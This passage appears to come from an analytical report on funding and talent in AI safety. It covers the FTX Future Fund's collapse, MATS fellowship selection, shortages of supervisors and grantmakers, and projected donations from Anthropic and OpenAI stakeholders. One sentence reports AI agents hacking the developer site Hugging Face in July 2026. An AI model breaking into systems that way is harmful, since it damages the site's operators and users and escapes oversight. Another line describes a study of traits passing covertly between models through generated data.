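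Outside both experiments, the fund's staff chose 25 projects themselves and gave them $73 million, more than half of the fund's money. This included about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview Philanthropy to give away. The staff had expected that other funders would largely have supported the best of these grants anyway. If so, part of the $73 million freed up other donors' money instead of adding new work.

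The fund could move this fast partly because 41 awards of at least $500,000 accounted for $109 million. Even so, a team of four or five committed $26 million to $33 million per person in four months, at least twice what each of NIH's overloaded AIDS staff had managed in all of 1986. The Future Fund reported no serious delays with its regrants, but it had over 100 part-time helpers and promised much less supervision after paying out the money.

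The fund's staff judged quality from their impressions after a few months, before most projects could have produced results. They planned a more systematic review when the regranting trial ended in the autumn.

### November 2022

In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. The company could not pay them because it had let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of their deposits. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

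Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because of promised money that never came. Those who had received their grants risked having to return them, because American bankruptcy law lets administrators repay creditors by recovering some of the payments a company made before it failed. In December FTX's new managers invited recipients of its donations to return the money and said they might otherwise sue. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, eventually agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

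Open Philanthropy could not easily replace the lost money. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022, which greatly reduced Moskovitz's fortune. That November, the foundation paused most new funding commitments for work on long-term risks while it reconsidered how good a grant had to be to be worth making. By the summer of 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants in AI safety, was publicly asking for donations because it could not fund all the applications it considered good.

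Todd's model would not have predicted this shortage. Without FTX's $16.5 billion, the surplus in 2021 would still have been $445 million a year, or $220 million if Moskovitz and Tuna's share had also halved. But the model added together money for every cause and treated all of it as available. In practice, one foundation controlled most of what remained, and a researcher's chance of a grant depended on how much that foundation chose to spend on AI safety in a given year.

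### Fast spending and reliance on one donor

The Future Fund failed because it lost its donor in November 2022, which would have happened however slowly it spent. The collapse is therefore not evidence about how fast it should have spent or whether its grants were good. The useful evidence about speed comes from earlier that year, when a three-week call for applications attracted mainly insiders and most of the money went to projects the staff already knew.

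Speed did affect how many people the collapse hurt. Within months of its launch, the fund had encouraged students and professionals to change careers, so when it failed they had little experience in the new field and few other funders to turn to. The Whitaker Foundation also expanded its field quickly, but it owned its endowment and told universities years ahead when it would close. The Future Fund, by contrast, relied on a young company whose founders could not easily turn their shares into cash.

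Setting aside each grant's full cost before the announcement would have protected grantees from an ordinary fall in the donor's wealth, but not fully in this case, because the administrators could try to recover even money that grantees had already received. Having several donors whose fortunes did not depend on the same markets would have helped more. In 2021, Todd had advised smaller donors to avoid investments that rose and fell with Facebook and cryptocurrency. The fortunes of the two main donors later fell within a single year.

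The fund's records could still provide a much better test of its grants. First reviewers scored about 340 of the open-call applications at 6 out of 10 or higher, and the fund rejected roughly 280 of these. A researcher could compare what those applicants did next with what similar applicants did after receiving money. The collapse also made it possible to compare people who were paid before November with people who had won similar grants but were still waiting for payment.

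## AI safety fellowships and the shortage of supervisors

Open Philanthropy chose seven AI fellows in 2018. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in the field in a single year. Many programmes accepted fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Employers still struggled to fill senior posts, because most fellows were beginners and AI safety had few experienced researchers to supervise them.

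### From application to job

Much of the public information about fellowships comes from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security). It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, whom it calls mentors, for ten to twelve weeks of full-time research. The mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, at non-profit organisations and in government. MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* pages give the size of three cohorts:

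| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

In 2026 MATS added an autumn cohort to its winter and summer ones.

Applicants fill in a general form, apply to particular mentors, and take tests that depend on the kind of research. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours of work on one application that did not lead to an offer: 4 on the general form, 13 on forms for individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a trial task.

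MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions data, covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out about a tenth of them and graded the rest. For experimental research, half the score came from research skills, 35 per cent from technical skills and 15 per cent from soft skills. Research experience in a distant subject counted for 60 per cent of its normal value. Mentors then reviewed the 804 people who reached the last stage and ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

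MATS gave each fellow that summer a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, or about $3.2 million for 120 fellows. It now offers a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 computing budget, which would cost $5.2 million for the same number. Housing, meals, travel, offices and staff are extra, so the full cost per fellow is well above the $43,200 for stipend and computing.

Some fellows continue for another six months or more. In spring 2024, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied to continue, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had found outside funding.

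MATS reported in 2026 that it had 527 alumni, and that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. About 10 per cent had co-founded organisations that were still active. MATS's latest figure for the share working in AI safety or security, which covers everyone who finished before 2026, is 75 per cent. The drop may only mean that some recent fellows were still looking for work.

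### What the alumni figures leave out

These percentages don't show where the alumni would have worked without MATS. The programme offers places to about one applicant in seventeen, and people that strong would often have entered the field anyway. The figure is much lower for ML4Good, a training programme whose alumni include people now at MATS. Its founder reports in *Best practices already exist* that about 150 of roughly 400 alumni work in the field. MATS may train people better, or it may choose people who are closer to getting a job.

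Asking alumni does not solve the problem. MATS received 123 replies to an alumni survey in 2025, but the people who replied were probably more successful and more attached to the programme than those who didn't. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a survey of several hundred people in the field by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). More than 60 per cent named a particular recruitment or training project as one of the main influences on their choice of career. They may well be right, but people cannot easily know what they would have done without the project, and the survey left out anyone who took a course and then went into another field.

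When an employer hires a former fellow, the field grows if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, but not if an equally good candidate would have filled it.

The 63 people on the waiting list would make a better comparison. Mentors had ranked them, so they should be similar to the fellows who got the last places, much as scientists who narrowly missed NIH grants were similar to those who narrowly won them. If 75 per cent of the lowest-ranked fellows worked in AI safety two years later, against 60 per cent of those on the waiting list, the programme would seem to have brought in 15 more people per hundred. With only about 60 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts. Many people on the waiting list would have joined another fellowship, so the comparison would measure what MATS added beyond other fellowships.

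### Employers want people who need little supervision

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, think tanks, non-profits, safety businesses and government bodies. They described plenty of talented beginners but too few senior people to train them. Each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors before quality fell, even when the organisation had money to hire more.

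Employers therefore looked for people who could choose their own research problems and be useful at once. A bad hire would waste scarce supervision, so they relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they already trusted. Ordinary academic references helped little because, in the report's words, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship gives a mentor several months to observe someone, but three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Some employers wanted four-week trials instead, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

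This caution is reasonable for each employer but probably prolongs the shortage. An organisation that trains a beginner gives up some of its best researchers' time, and another employer may then hire that person. Every organisation would prefer someone else to do the training, which is a good reason for a donor to pay for it.

The interviews give useful evidence of how employers think, but they cannot measure the shortage. MATS chose the organisations itself, and Teichman summarised impressions instead of counting answers. The sample included few people who worked on governance and no rejected applicants. Employers may say that good people are scarce when they are offering too little pay, and only data on salaries and vacancies could reveal this. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but could not hire because of internal limits on staff numbers, like those that held back NIH's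 AIDS programme in the 1980s.

Żurek also concluded that senior researchers were scarcer than junior ones, but relied heavily on MATS's publications, so the review is only partly independent evidence.

### How fast the number of supervisors can grow

A simple model shows how long such a shortage might last. Let M(t) be the number of supervisors in year t. Suppose that each trains 2 people a year and that 20 per cent of those people eventually become supervisors, starting four years after their training began. Suppose also that 5 per cent of supervisors leave each year. Then:

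M(t+1) = 0.95 M(t) + 0.4 M(t−3)

The 0.4 is 2 trainees per supervisor multiplied by the 20 per cent of trainees who become ready to supervise. If a field has 100 supervisors now and had 60 three years ago, those 60 trained 120 people, of whom 24 will be ready to supervise next year. Five of the current supervisors will leave, so the field will have 119 next year.

To find the long-run growth rate, suppose M is multiplied by g every year. The equation becomes g⁴ = 0.95g³ + 0.4, which gives g of about 1.19. The number of supervisors therefore grows by about 19 per cent a year and doubles about every four years. Money can speed this up only by changing one of the inputs or bringing in supervisors from outside.

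All four inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on some of them:

| Assumption changed | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Each supervisor trains 4 people a year | 31% |
| New supervisors are ready after two years | 27% |
| 10% of supervisors leave each year | 16% |
| Only 10% of trainees become supervisors | 10% |

Having each supervisor train 4 people helps only if those people learn as much as before. If the heavier load halves the share who become supervisors, growth returns to 19 per cent.

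MATS employs research managers to help its mentors get more done. MATS reported in a review of its winter 2023–24 cohort that this made the median mentor 10 per cent more productive. If mentors used all of that gain to train more people, growth would rise only to about 20 per cent. A research manager who took over most of the day-to-day supervision might make a much bigger difference. Żurek notes that such managers do not need to be great researchers, although they are hard to find.

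The number of MATS mentors grew from 57 to 100 in one year, much faster than the model allows. Many of the new mentors had presumably been doing research already, so MATS was using more of the field's existing supervisors. It can't keep doing that indefinitely, but the increase suggests that it wasn't yet close to the limit.

MATS has turned away would-be mentors. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied to mentor a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept 80 fellows. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 took part. If more of the applicants were good enough to mentor, MATS's immediate shortage was of places rather than supervisors, and it could have trained more people with a larger budget.

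Some of the people who applied to be mentors may not have been good enough, because MATS selects mentors partly on experts' opinions of their research directions. Supervising one or two fellows for three months is also a much smaller commitment than managing junior employees for years. The shortage that employers described is probably mostly of people willing and able to do the longer job.

Experienced people from other professions could do some of the supervising sooner than today's fellows. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with professionals making serious efforts to enter the field. But *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* identifies only one possible entry route designed for mid-career professionals, a workshop that might never run again. If a field with 100 supervisors recruited 10 more from outside every year, its growth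 in the first year would rise from 19 to 29 per cent. The benefit would shrink as the field grew, unless it recruited more people each year.

### What selection can detect

*C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another part of MATS's unsigned analysis, reports that the information in applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. Even these modest figures may be too high, because each is based on only 55 to 67 fellows.

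The overview of the analysis, MATS (2026), reports that the coding test predicted fairly well who would get in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, and it recommends giving the test less weight. But mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, many of whom must have done well on the test, so their ratings cannot show how people with very low scores would have performed.

Senior researchers also find beginners hard to judge in person. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) reports how promising 60 junior people seemed to an anonymous senior researcher when they met, and how promising they seemed later. The average rating barely changed, but the typical rating moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher recalled these first impressions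 years later, so the real errors may have been larger.

A rough calculation suggests that such errors could exclude many of the best applicants. If application scores explain a quarter of the variation in later performance (a correlation of 0.5), and both follow a normal distribution, a programme that accepts the top-scoring 6 per cent would admit only about a quarter of the applicants who would later perform in the top 6 per cent. With a correlation of 0.7, it would admit about 40 per cent of them. Interviews and trial tasks should improve selection, and a good applicant who is rejected once can try again or apply elsewhere.

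Programmes could lose fewer of these people with little effort. Żurek suggests telling strong candidates that they narrowly missed a place, sharing their details with other programmes if they agree, and letting them skip the first round elsewhere. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that direct people to other opportunities.

### What rejection rates say about scarcity

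An acceptance rate below 3 per cent is weak evidence that the field has far more capable people than it needs, because one person may apply to many programmes. If 1,000 people each apply to five programmes, and each programme accepts 3 per cent of its applicants, as many as 150 people, or 15 per cent, will find a place.

Żurek says many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for. A programme that rejects 97 per cent of its applicants and still has empty places needs more applicants who meet its standard, or a better way of recognising them. A lack of money or places alone would not explain the vacancies. The rejection rate alone does not show whether the standard is right.

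### Did larger cohorts do worse?

In the discussion of Kidd (2025), *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, wrote that the standard of its fellows had risen with every cohort for four years, citing mentors' ratings, test scores and later jobs. MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025.

One critic replied that the median fellow had clearly become worse. The critic accepted that recent fellows might be better at machine learning, but said many could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had fallen slightly, and remembered both more impressive people and more very weak ones in the fourth. The early cohorts could draw on people who had cared about AI safety for years, but most of those people had since applied.

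MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors' ratings of fellows in four successive cohorts averaged 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. The share of fellows who scored 8 or more rose from 22 per cent in the first cohort to 40 per cent in the last, though not steadily. These ratings show no sign that the qualities mentors reward declined as the cohorts grew.

The ratings cannot settle the argument, because the mentors changed from one cohort to the next and may have compared fellows with one another instead of with earlier cohorts. Mentors were also supposed to rate research ability and understanding of AI safety separately, but fellows who scored well on one usually scored well on the other. The critic was worried about understanding of AI safety, which a mentor impressed by a fellow's experiments may not have judged carefully. Fellows may have become better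 at research and less interested in the reasons for doing it, which would suit only some employers.

### Competition from AI companies

AI companies now train newcomers too. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's first fellows later joined the company full time. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September 2026. Anthropic describes one fellowship project in which a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference.

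A fellow who joins an AI company's safety team may still publish and later supervise others, and several companies supply MATS with mentors. But when fellows join companies, non-profits and governments have fewer people to hire. Kidd writes that the leading AI companies grew two- or threefold a year after 2022, so they could absorb a large share of the people fellowships train. If the companies also hire supervisors who then stop training newcomers, the effect on the field is the same as if those supervisors had left. In the model above, raising the annual loss of supervisors from 5 to 10 per cent cuts growth to 16 per cent.

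Some people leave safety work altogether. Another commenter on Kidd's post had helped with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect was persuading one person to care about AI, and that person then took a job at OpenAI making its systems more capable.

### AI tools and the demand for beginners

AI tools are changing which researchers employers want. Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents began to build whole software features by themselves. Senior engineers got far more out of these agents because they could see when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite.

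When interviewed, employers still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established research programme. They expected to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years, and to put more weight on judgement about which problems are worth studying. Most of the technical organisations expected people who could create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. By spring 2026, Żurek thought AI was already shifting demand towards senior people.

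This could make the shortage of supervisors worse. Researchers usually learn judgement by doing junior work under someone who already has it, so if employers offer fewer junior posts, fewer people will become supervisors. In the model, halving the share of trainees who become supervisors cuts growth from 19 to 10 per cent. But AI agents may also reduce the number of supervisors the field needs. A senior researcher who can direct many agents could use more money immediately, by buying computing power instead of hiring and training people.

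### Operations and policy staff

Fellowships mostly select for research ability, which is less helpful to an organisation that needs somebody to run it. Żurek found that operations posts were among the hardest to fill. They often drew hundreds of applicants, but almost none met the employer's requirements. Organisations could recruit accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but wanted people who already knew it to manage programmes and staff. Without a head of operations, an organisation may be unable to hire several researchers, so the shortage also affects research.

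Żurek counted 15 to 20 policy fellowships and guessed that they produced several hundred people a year. At least a few had unfilled places. Some government jobs require a particular citizenship, security clearance or degree, and many policy jobs are in Washington or Brussels. Teichman's interviewees, only a few of whom worked on governance, said that technically strong candidates often did not know how government made decisions. They thought people learned this best by working in government, so training more people for policy work depends partly on officials being willing to take interns.

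Kidd thinks a shortage of founders, grantmakers and people who recruit and train newcomers is holding back the field's growth and has made its jobs and fellowships so hard to get. In autumn 2026 MATS introduced a track for founders and recruiters. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, goes further, arguing that many people now joining large safety organisations would do more good by starting or joining organisations that bring others into the field. That may be true of someone who would otherwise do research alone, but the case is much weaker for a researcher who could soon supervise others, because newcomers would lose a potential supervisor.

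## AI safety in 2026: large donations and few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, roughly 140 times the entire 2015 grant round. Far more may follow, because Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away a large part of their shares, and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. But in early December 2026, most of the Anthropic donors could not yet sell their shares, and nobody knew how much of the money would go to AI safety. Coefficient also had too few grantmakers to spend the money it already had.

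### What funders were already spending

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it had directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before. More than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

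If so, AI would receive about half. The $1 billion figure comes from Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post he wrote in May to recruit staff. The figure was a forecast for the year and covers only Good Ventures' money.

Individual grants have also grown. In November 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that Coefficient helped start, received $36 million, about five times the total shared by the 37 winning teams of 2015. When AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach.

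The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has so far given much less to AI safety than its wealth might suggest. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina Finance that AI wrote from public information, puts the foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, of which $40.5 million went to 208 American community organisations. In October 2026 the foundation announced another $50 million for 163 non-profits that provide local services, arts and journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Neither round was for AI safety research.

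The OpenAI Foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026. In eight months it approved $1 billion of commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars. One of the three programmes on its website, "AI resilience", supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks. It is unclear how much of the $1 billion was for this programme.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion. The promised donations would come from other shares, not from the proceeds of this sale.

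Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, valued at $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). In its filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom, and they may not be able to sell some of their shares until November 2027.

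About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion at $95 a share. Most staff cannot sell or give away their shares for up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027.

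The company has also put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which has no timetable for spending. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to non-profits and direct payments to groups of people as possible uses, and gives AI's effects on workers as an example. The company intends to keep most of its safety research in-house, so the fund may add little to the budgets of independent safety groups.

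All these sums rise and fall with the share price. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the price fell to $73.85 in late November and closed at $106.45 on the 30th. On 4 December it reached $124.17 and dropped to $114.44 within the first minutes of trading, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The table values the promised shares at those prices, in billions of dollars. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

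| Share price | Founders | Staff and company match | Public Benefit Fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (late November low) | 100 | 59 | 63 | 221 |
| $83 (listing price) | 112 | 66 | 70 | 249 |
| $106.45 (30 November close) | 144 | 85 | 90 | 319 |
| $124.17 (4 December high) | 168 | 99 | 105 | 372 |

The total changed by $150 billion in less than two weeks, which is about 150 times what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in the year. An organisation cannot sensibly plan its budget from such figures until the donors have sold the shares.

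### Ransohoff's projection and what might reach AI safety

The best-known forecast of AI philanthropy is by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, made it in May, before Anthropic listed, from three sums:

OpenAI Foundation: 26% of $850 billion ≈ $220 billion

Anthropic's founders: 80% of 13% of $900 billion ≈ $90 billion

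Anthropic's staff: about $60 billion

The total is $370 billion. If the donors spend 10 per cent of it a year, they will give away $37 billion annually. If both companies double in value and the donors spend 15 per cent, they will give away about $100 billion a year. These projections cover every cause the donors might support, from malaria to animal welfare.

Both the wealth and the rate of spending are uncertain. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the OpenAI Foundation's stake at $130 billion in October, which implies a value of only $500 billion for the company. The second Sina article, *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026), cites a tax filing that puts the foundation's assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly in OpenAI shares and warrants. Ransohoff assumed that Anthropic's founders owned about 13 per cent of the company. The $112 billion pledge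 implies a stake of about 9 per cent, so the pledge grew much less than the company's value did between May and November.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, discussed the forecast with Berger at a public event in July. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Reich says that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4 billion to $6 billion annually. However, money already set aside for charity should move faster than wealth in general. Reich also thought the forecast could be far too low if donors expect AI to transform the world soon. Berger considered 10 per cent reasonable but doubted that anyone could predict the early years.

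American charities already receive around $600 billion a year, so philanthropy as a whole could probably absorb another $40 billion. Berger pointed out that this was roughly how much the American government cut from foreign aid in 2025, and that the new money could at least replace the lost aid. But AI safety is a small field, and even $4 billion a year would be four times what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026.

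At the listing price, Anthropic staff pledges and the company's match are worth $66 billion, and the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion. If the donors pay out 10 per cent a year and give a tenth of that to AI safety, the field will receive about $1.8 billion more each year. If they pay out 20 per cent and give a third, it will receive about $12 billion. The fractions are guesses, so these estimates are rough, but even the lower one would more than double the field's largest source of grants. Little of the money could arrive before spring 2027, and much of the founders' share may come only in 2028.

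### The case that grantmakers are the bottleneck

Muehlhauser expects dozens of donors to try to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. He argues that most of this money is held up because very few people can find and check good uses for it. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

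Coefficient's grantmakers assess proposals and renew earlier grants, but they also create new organisations. They look for something important that nobody is doing, find a person to lead it, and help that person start quickly. Muehlhauser thinks dozens of such projects are missing. His examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and technology to verify that parties are keeping an agreement about AI.

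Starting an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application. Coefficient therefore closed one of its open calls to free staff for this work, although Muehlhauser would have preferred to do both. He says founders are scarce too, but grantmakers with more time can find more of them, often outside their own networks.

Coefficient's recent record gives the argument some support. Its technical AI safety team roughly tripled in about a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Its staff judged that the average value of each dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the added grants must have been about as good as the earlier ones, and the field could have used much more money in 2024. But this was the staff's view of their own grants, and most of the projects were too new to have produced results.

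The workload Muehlhauser describes is heavy even by the standards of NIH's overloaded AIDS staff in 1986, who each managed $13 million, or nearly $40 million in today's prices.

### Why not just fund the groups everyone knows?

One reader, who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), found the shortage hard to believe. The reader named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF asks people who know the field to spend a month or two allocating millions of dollars in grants. The reader asked why, if this works, Coefficient can't do the same.

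Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might lack money. It might be looking for other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient. Its uses for more money might be good but fall below Coefficient's standard. Its needs might have grown since its last grant, or it might be waiting for staff to review it. He added that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas his team planned to spend much of its new staff time on strategy and creating projects.

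The last two reasons partly support the reader's point, since a quick top-up for a known group would need little investigation. But the five grants would total $50 million, only 5 per cent of Coefficient's plan for the year. Known organisations could take some of the money at once, but the larger problem would remain.

Another reader tried to measure the shortage, assuming that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. If the average organisation had ten people, each grantmaker would have fewer than three organisations to look after. Many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and did not need grants.

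A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and, more importantly, that the ratio leaves out people who would enter the field if offered money and a project. The reader was not convinced, because almost anybody could be counted as a potential entrant. The reader also thought some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

Both are right about part of the problem. We cannot infer from the number of existing workers how many useful organisations are missing. But if the reason for having more grantmakers is to start those organisations, the case depends on how often new ones succeed. A third reader, who had found that most efforts to build a field are very hard, made this the central question. Muehlhauser reports "strong success" so far but gives no count. A list of the founders Coefficient had recruited and what each had achieved would be much better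 evidence.

### Could Coefficient lower its standards?

Several readers asked why an organisation with money to spare would end a hiring round with posts unfilled instead of hiring the next-best applicant. They had more reason to ask after one of them posted a rejection email in which Coefficient said that more than 1,500 people had applied. Coefficient had earlier extended the deadline because it had too few applications, and people who had followed its appeals felt misled, much as the rejected applicants of 2019 had.

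Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient sometimes hired the runner-up, but would not hire people below its standard, partly because managers' time was also scarce. He did not think every grantmaker needed long experience. Several people he hired during or just after university directed large sums within 18 months. But Coefficient could take on only so many early-career staff before it needed more experienced managers. His former colleague Julian Hazell agreed that the shortage of senior people was the tighter constraint.

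Whether a weaker grantmaker is worth hiring depends on how much of a manager's time the training takes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a grant loses 20 per cent of its value if it waits a year, and that the new hire would move $30 million in grants worth 90 per cent as much as usual. Leaving the money in the bank for a year would preserve only 80 per cent of its value, so the hire gains $3 million. Suppose also that the manager who trains the newcomer would otherwise move $100 million a year. If training takes 5 per cent of the manager's time, $5 million of grants wait a year and lose $1 million in value, so the hire is still worthwhile. If it takes 20 per cent, the loss is $4 million and Coefficient would do better to leave the post empty.

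The calculation assumes that a weaker grantmaker makes slightly worse grants, not harmful ones. One reader thought Coefficient's 2017 grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and a few mistakes of that size could outweigh many adequate grants. Coefficient could limit this risk by giving new grantmakers small budgets first. Another reader proposed starting people with very small grants or part-time work, then giving the best of them larger budgets. The FTX Future Fund similarly gave more money to regrantors whose choices it liked.

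Coefficient could also investigate each grant less thoroughly. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post had the impression that funders across the field had begun doing this over the previous year. Another reader noted that legal and administrative work grows with the number of grants, whatever their size, so less thorough investigation would save less time than one might expect.

### Spending more with few new people

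The simplest way to save grantmakers' time is to give a proven group a larger grant. Redwood received $36 million in one grant. At the Future Fund's average of $185,000, regrantors would have had to find about 195 projects to give away the same amount. But a group has to hire to use the extra money, and it competes with everyone else for the few researchers who can supervise. The studies of NIH laboratories suggest that extra money for an existing team buys more work of about the same quality, which is good if the work was already valuable.

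One Coefficient grantmaker explained that, when handling renewals, staff sometimes persuade a group to enter a new area or help it make an important hire. This takes time, but it may do more for the group's capacity than the money alone.

Delegated budgets add grantmakers without adding full-time staff. SFF's temporary grantmakers and the Future Fund's regrantors were people who already knew the field. But a researcher who spends two months choosing grants loses two months of research. Delegation works best for projects that already exist.

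Open calls can reach people whom no grantmaker knows, but funders must read many applications and reject most of them, as the Future Fund did. A funder that closes its call, as Coefficient did, saves that work but is more likely to miss an unknown applicant with a good idea. Outside specialists could do much of the assessment for a fee, as one of Muehlhauser's readers suggested and as NIH's reviewers have long done. Independent specialists are harder to find in AI, though, because so many people in the field work for AI companies. A language model could also make a first selection, as MATS lets one do with fellowship applications, but it would help much less in persuading someone to found an organisation.

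Funding computing power takes very little grantmaking, because a funder can multiply an existing project's budget in one decision. MATS gives each fellow $24,000 of computing for about three months, or roughly $100,000 a year. Giving 1,400 people ten times that amount would cost about $1.4 billion a year, more than Coefficient plans to spend on AI in 2026. The field could not really use that much, since many of its members work on policy or can use an employer's computers. Extra computing also helps little if nobody has time to design the experiments and interpret the results.

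AI agents may ease the shortage of experienced researchers by doing some of the work. Since experienced people get the most out of agents, money for them should go first to researchers who can already tell a good result from a bad one. That judgment is especially important in safety research, because a mistaken finding that a system is safe could do more harm than no finding. The shortage would then limit how many results can be checked instead of how many newcomers can be trained.

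Muehlhauser writes that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to automate all of AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, a training programme that takes four years to produce a supervisor is much too slow, and donors should probably spend more on computing and senior researchers now. The same forecast could justify holding some money back, since a dollar may buy far more research once agents improve. But waiting would be a mistake if the most dangerous systems arrived before then.

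A donor who finds no good use for money in AI safety can also give it to another cause. Reich suggested GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, as a default for donors who are unsure what to fund. In Adler's terms, GiveDirectly's results could serve as the minimum return. AI safety would then reach the limit of its absorptive capacity when the next grant would do less good than giving the same money to GiveDirectly.

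### Money that may never leave an account

Many of the new donors are young, have full-time jobs and may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax benefit and let them recommend grants later. American law doesn't require these funds to pay out a minimum amount. Reich called them "a scandal" because the firms that run them earn fees for as long as the money stays in the accounts.

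Berger was less worried because he believed that such funds paid out about 20 per cent a year on average, while private foundations must spend only 5 per cent. He also thought other features of the tax system favoured the rich much more. Reich answered that some donors give nothing, which the average does not show. If half the money sits in accounts that pay out 40 per cent and half in accounts that pay out nothing, the average is still 20 per cent. He advised anyone who uses a fund to commit to spending 10 to 20 per cent of it each year.

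Reich also said that new donors want to be effective, to spend their money within their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of these. He suggested giving the money to an organisation such as Coefficient, which has about 180 staff. In AI safety, this would send still more money to the grantmakers who are already overloaded, unless the donors also paid for more grantmakers.

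### Dependence on two AI companies

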